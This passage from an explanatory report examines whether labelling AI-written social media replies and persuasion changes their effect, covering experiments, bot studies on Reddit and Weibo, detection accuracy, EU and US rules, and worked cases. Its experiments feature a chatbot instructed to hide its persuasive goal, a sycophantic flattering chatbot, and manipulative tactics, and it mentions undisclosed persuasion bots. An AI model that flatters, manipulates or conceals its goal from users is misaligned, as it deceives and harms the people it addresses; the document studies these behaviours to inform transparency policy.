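A label can also tell people what the AI is trying to do. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 and behaved the same way for everyone, but participants saw different information:

| What participants saw | Average change in support, in points out of 100 |
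|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label in the EU's design | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label may have failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98–99% said afterward that they had talked to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore caution that their result doesn't show whether labels help in a social media feed, where readers may not know who wrote a post. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is more informative on that point because its readers didn't all know who wrote the message. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written it and 31% thought AI had, but adding the label still made no difference.

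Disclosing the goal also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and favor stronger penalties against it. But the disclosure quoted an instruction to hide the goal, so participants may have objected to the concealment as much as to the goal. A charity that says "We support the hostel and want to change your mind" might lose less support.

In two other 2026 experiments, warnings about an AI's behavior also lowered people's trust in it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a basic AI disclosure had no significant effect on how people perceived a chatbot that flattered them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered trust but had little effect on the chatbot's influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics as it used them. People who saw these warnings trusted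 the chatbot's intentions less and planned to rely less on its advice. Trust in AI in general fell among people with and without the warnings, and both groups learned the chatbot's real goal at the end. Using a manipulative chatbot may therefore make people more suspicious of honest ones.

### Visible bots on Reddit and Weibo

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested on Reddit, rather than in a survey, whether people react differently to an apparent human and an obvious bot. The experiment collected 2,442 observations of relatively inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. Some users received a $1 award from an account that looked human, others received one from an account that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop", and a control group received nothing. The message with the award praised the user's logic,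 empathy or moral integrity, or said that the user had won a lottery.

Recipients were more likely to write back to the apparent human than to the bot. None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours, and those who received a lottery award from the bot posted less than the control group (p = 0.027). That may be a chance result, because the researchers tested many differences and did not apply the correction they had planned. They also found no significant difference in activity between people who received lottery awards from the bot and those who received them from the apparent human, so the impersonal message could explain the lower activity. The experiment tested awards rather than arguments, so it provides little evidence about persuasion.

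Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, runs an openly automated account called CommentRobot that uses a language model to comment on people's posts. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a study of more than 106,000 posts from January 2024 found that posts with a comment from the bot received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. The additional discussion was often between people rather than with the bot. The bot's comments did not lead people to post more overall, but the study, *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, found that they encouraged more posts involving the bot.

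An obvious bot can therefore start a conversation, but the main analysis covered users who had tagged the bot in their posts. Someone who receives an uninvited correction may be less welcoming. A label also doesn't make a bad reply harmless. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) describes a bot replying "Good good good" to a user who wrote that they would be in their grave by the time anyone saw the post.

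### Can readers tell without a label?

Readers can sometimes recognize AI-written counterspeech, but not reliably enough to make labels unnecessary. Song and colleagues' research assistants spotted most of Llama 2's replies but not those from the fine-tuned version, and the paid workers' template replies also confused them. A classifier trained for the task did better than the assistants, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on replies from a plain prompt and 0.86 on those from the fine-tuned model.

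Ordinary readers do worse. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people real Reddit conversations, each next to an AI-generated one on the same topic. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was higher when the AI conversation came from GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Llama 3 (56%). The most successful participants often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor. The task is harder on a real forum, where readers have no human version for comparison.

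Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested whether classifiers could tell replies by real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit from one-sentence imitations by nine open-weight models. The classifiers were at least 85% accurate at first, and still 70–80% accurate after the researchers tried to make the imitations more human. Toxicity was one of the best clues, since people were ruder than the models. Making the imitations harder to detect also moved their meaning further from what the real users had written.

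Even 80% accuracy is too low for accusing individuals of using AI. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 replies, more than four in five accusations would be false because AI-written replies would be so rare. Most posts flagged as hateful may be harmless for the same reason. These studies also used old models, and text from newer ones may be harder to detect.

### Why disclose if it changes so little?

Readers use the source of a message to judge what other people do and think, as well as whether to believe the message. For example, the comment "Most parents I know still use the pool" is evidence if a parent wrote it and worthless if a model made it up. Similarly, a council learns more about local opinion from ten neighbors who support a hostel than from ten supportive replies written by one program. A label disclosing AI use lets readers count people correctly, even if it doesn't make the arguments less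 convincing.

Disclosure also helps with accountability if it names someone responsible for the message. If a correction gives the wrong chlorine limit, a parent who reads it needs to know whom to ask for a retraction. A label such as "Drafted with AI and checked by the county health office" includes that information, unlike "AI-generated" alone.

People put time and emotion into arguments because they think someone is listening. A user who spends an hour answering an undisclosed bot has lost that hour, whether or not the bot's argument was right. Cima and colleagues warn that people may react badly if they feel deceived or dismissed by an automated tool. Because labels have only a weak effect on persuasion, a group with a good argument can usually disclose its use of AI and remain about as persuasive, which undermines a common excuse for secrecy.

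### Objections to labels

Labels may stigmatize people who used AI only to edit. A refugee who writes a reply in a second language and asks a model to correct the grammar could get the same label as a bot. *LLM or Human?* cites research in which people considered writers less qualified when they were labeled as using AI, even though they trusted the text just as much. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or written by humans. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean no person had been involved. This is a good argument against using one label for every use of AI. More exact wording, such as "I wrote this and used AI to fix my English", might reduce the misunderstanding.

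Bad actors will ignore disclosure rules, and honest labels could help them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. If honest groups label their bots, readers may assume that every unlabeled account is a person. But a disclosure rule gives a platform grounds to remove a hidden bot without proving that its claims are false. The platform can look for suspicious behavior across accounts instead of judging single replies.

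Anonymous speech is also valuable. An abuse survivor may want to answer a post without giving a name, and might use AI to disguise a recognizable writing style. An AI-use label doesn't reveal who the writer is, but checking that every account belongs to a real person could. Requiring disclosure from automated accounts and organizations therefore makes more sense than making every individual prove who wrote each sentence.

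### Where editing ends

Whether the person supplied the point and the reasons for it is a better test of authorship than the share of words AI wrote, because no fixed percentage separates editing from authorship. The woman whose grandmother came to the town as a refugee is still the author if a model shortens her story. If she types only "argue with this" and posts the result, the argument came from the model, even though she agrees with it.

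How people use AI affects whether they feel the result is theirs. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) compared four ways of writing counterspeech. Compared with people who wrote alone, only those who used AI without guidance felt their messages were significantly less reflective of their genuine thoughts. But a message that feels like the writer's own may still misrepresent them, since Röttger and colleagues found that people often accepted text that changed how they came across.

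Reviewers take responsibility for an AI draft when they check the evidence, change the wording and can reject the draft, even if AI wrote most of the words. Approving drafts without reading them isn't enough. In a related distinction, the EU's AI Act requires developers to make AI-generated text detectable by machines, unless the tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote.

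### The rules in December 2026

The main legal rules for text on social media are narrower than the phrase "AI disclosure law" suggests:

| Rule | In effect since | What it does | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2, 2025 | Bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort people's decisions | Applies only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
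| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | Requires providers of AI that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is AI | No notice needed if this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | August 2, 2026 | Requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest | No label needed if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility |
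| California's bot disclosure law | July 1, 2019 | Bans bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote | A clear disclosure is enough to comply |

Article 5 also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or economic situation in similarly harmful ways. A polite correction is very unlikely to break either ban. Separate EU rules require political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see these rules as a better model for persuasive AI.

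The United States has no general federal equivalent. Congress passed neither of the two labeling bills introduced in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *labeling ai generated content may not change its persuasiveness*. Newer state laws mostly cover other situations. Maine and Utah regulate businesses that use AI to deal with consumers, while New York and California have rules for companion chatbots. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

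Platforms have their own rules. Oda and colleagues explain that Reddit's customary guidelines for bots encourage developers to put "bot" in the account name. Individual communities can be stricter, and r/ChangeMyView already banned undisclosed AI-written comments when the Zurich team posted there. X's developer policy requires automated accounts to state what they are and who is responsible for them, and its automation rules prohibit mass unsolicited replies. Meta requires labels on realistic AI-generated video and audio, but not on ordinary text. It also bans networks of fake accounts, whether people or AI write their posts.

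AI developers restrict political persuasion to different degrees. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic narrowed its own ban in September 2025 to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Google prohibits users from deceptively claiming that a human alone created AI-generated content, and Meta's terms for its Llama models ban passing off their output as human-written. Developers can enforce such terms on their online services, but not easily on downloaded models. Companies revise these policies often, so a group should check the current version before starting a campaign.

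### Applying the rules to three cases

Suppose the woman writes about her grandmother, has AI correct the grammar, and posts the reply herself. The EU's labeling duty for text doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, and California's law doesn't treat her account as a bot because she decides what it posts. She should still check the community's rules. If they don't require a label, she has little reason to add one, though she shouldn't deny using AI if someone asks. If the model supplied the main arguments, a short note saying so would be more honest.

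A refugee charity has AI draft 30 replies about the cost of the hostel, and an employee checks and approves each one. Article 50(4) could apply because the replies inform the public about a local issue, but the charity probably qualifies for the exception if the employee really reviews the replies and the charity takes editorial responsibility for them. Approving the replies without reading them would put that exception at risk. California's law probably doesn't apply, because it defines a bot as an account where all or almost all posts are not the result of a person.

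The charity may still break its AI developer's terms. For example, OpenAI may consider the replies lobbying if they are meant to influence the council's vote on the hostel. If the replies are part of a political advertising campaign, EU rules may also require the charity to name itself as the sponsor. Even where the law requires no disclosure, the charity should post from its own account and say in the profile that it supports the hostel, drafts replies with AI and has a person check them. Readers then know why the charity is replying and that it uses AI, and they won't think its 30 replies came from 30 different supporters.

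The third case is an account that finds complaints about the pool and answers them without human review. In the EU, whoever puts the bot into service probably has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI by their first interaction. A line in the profile may not be enough, because many people will see only the reply. The exception for reviewed text doesn't apply because no human reviews the replies.

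In California, the same bot could hide that it is a bot without breaking the bot law, because a correction about chlorine isn't meant to sell anything or influence an election. If the town held a referendum on closing the pool, a hidden bot that tried to sway the vote would be illegal. In either case, X would require the operator to identify the account as a bot, and could still remove it for sending unsolicited replies to large numbers of people.
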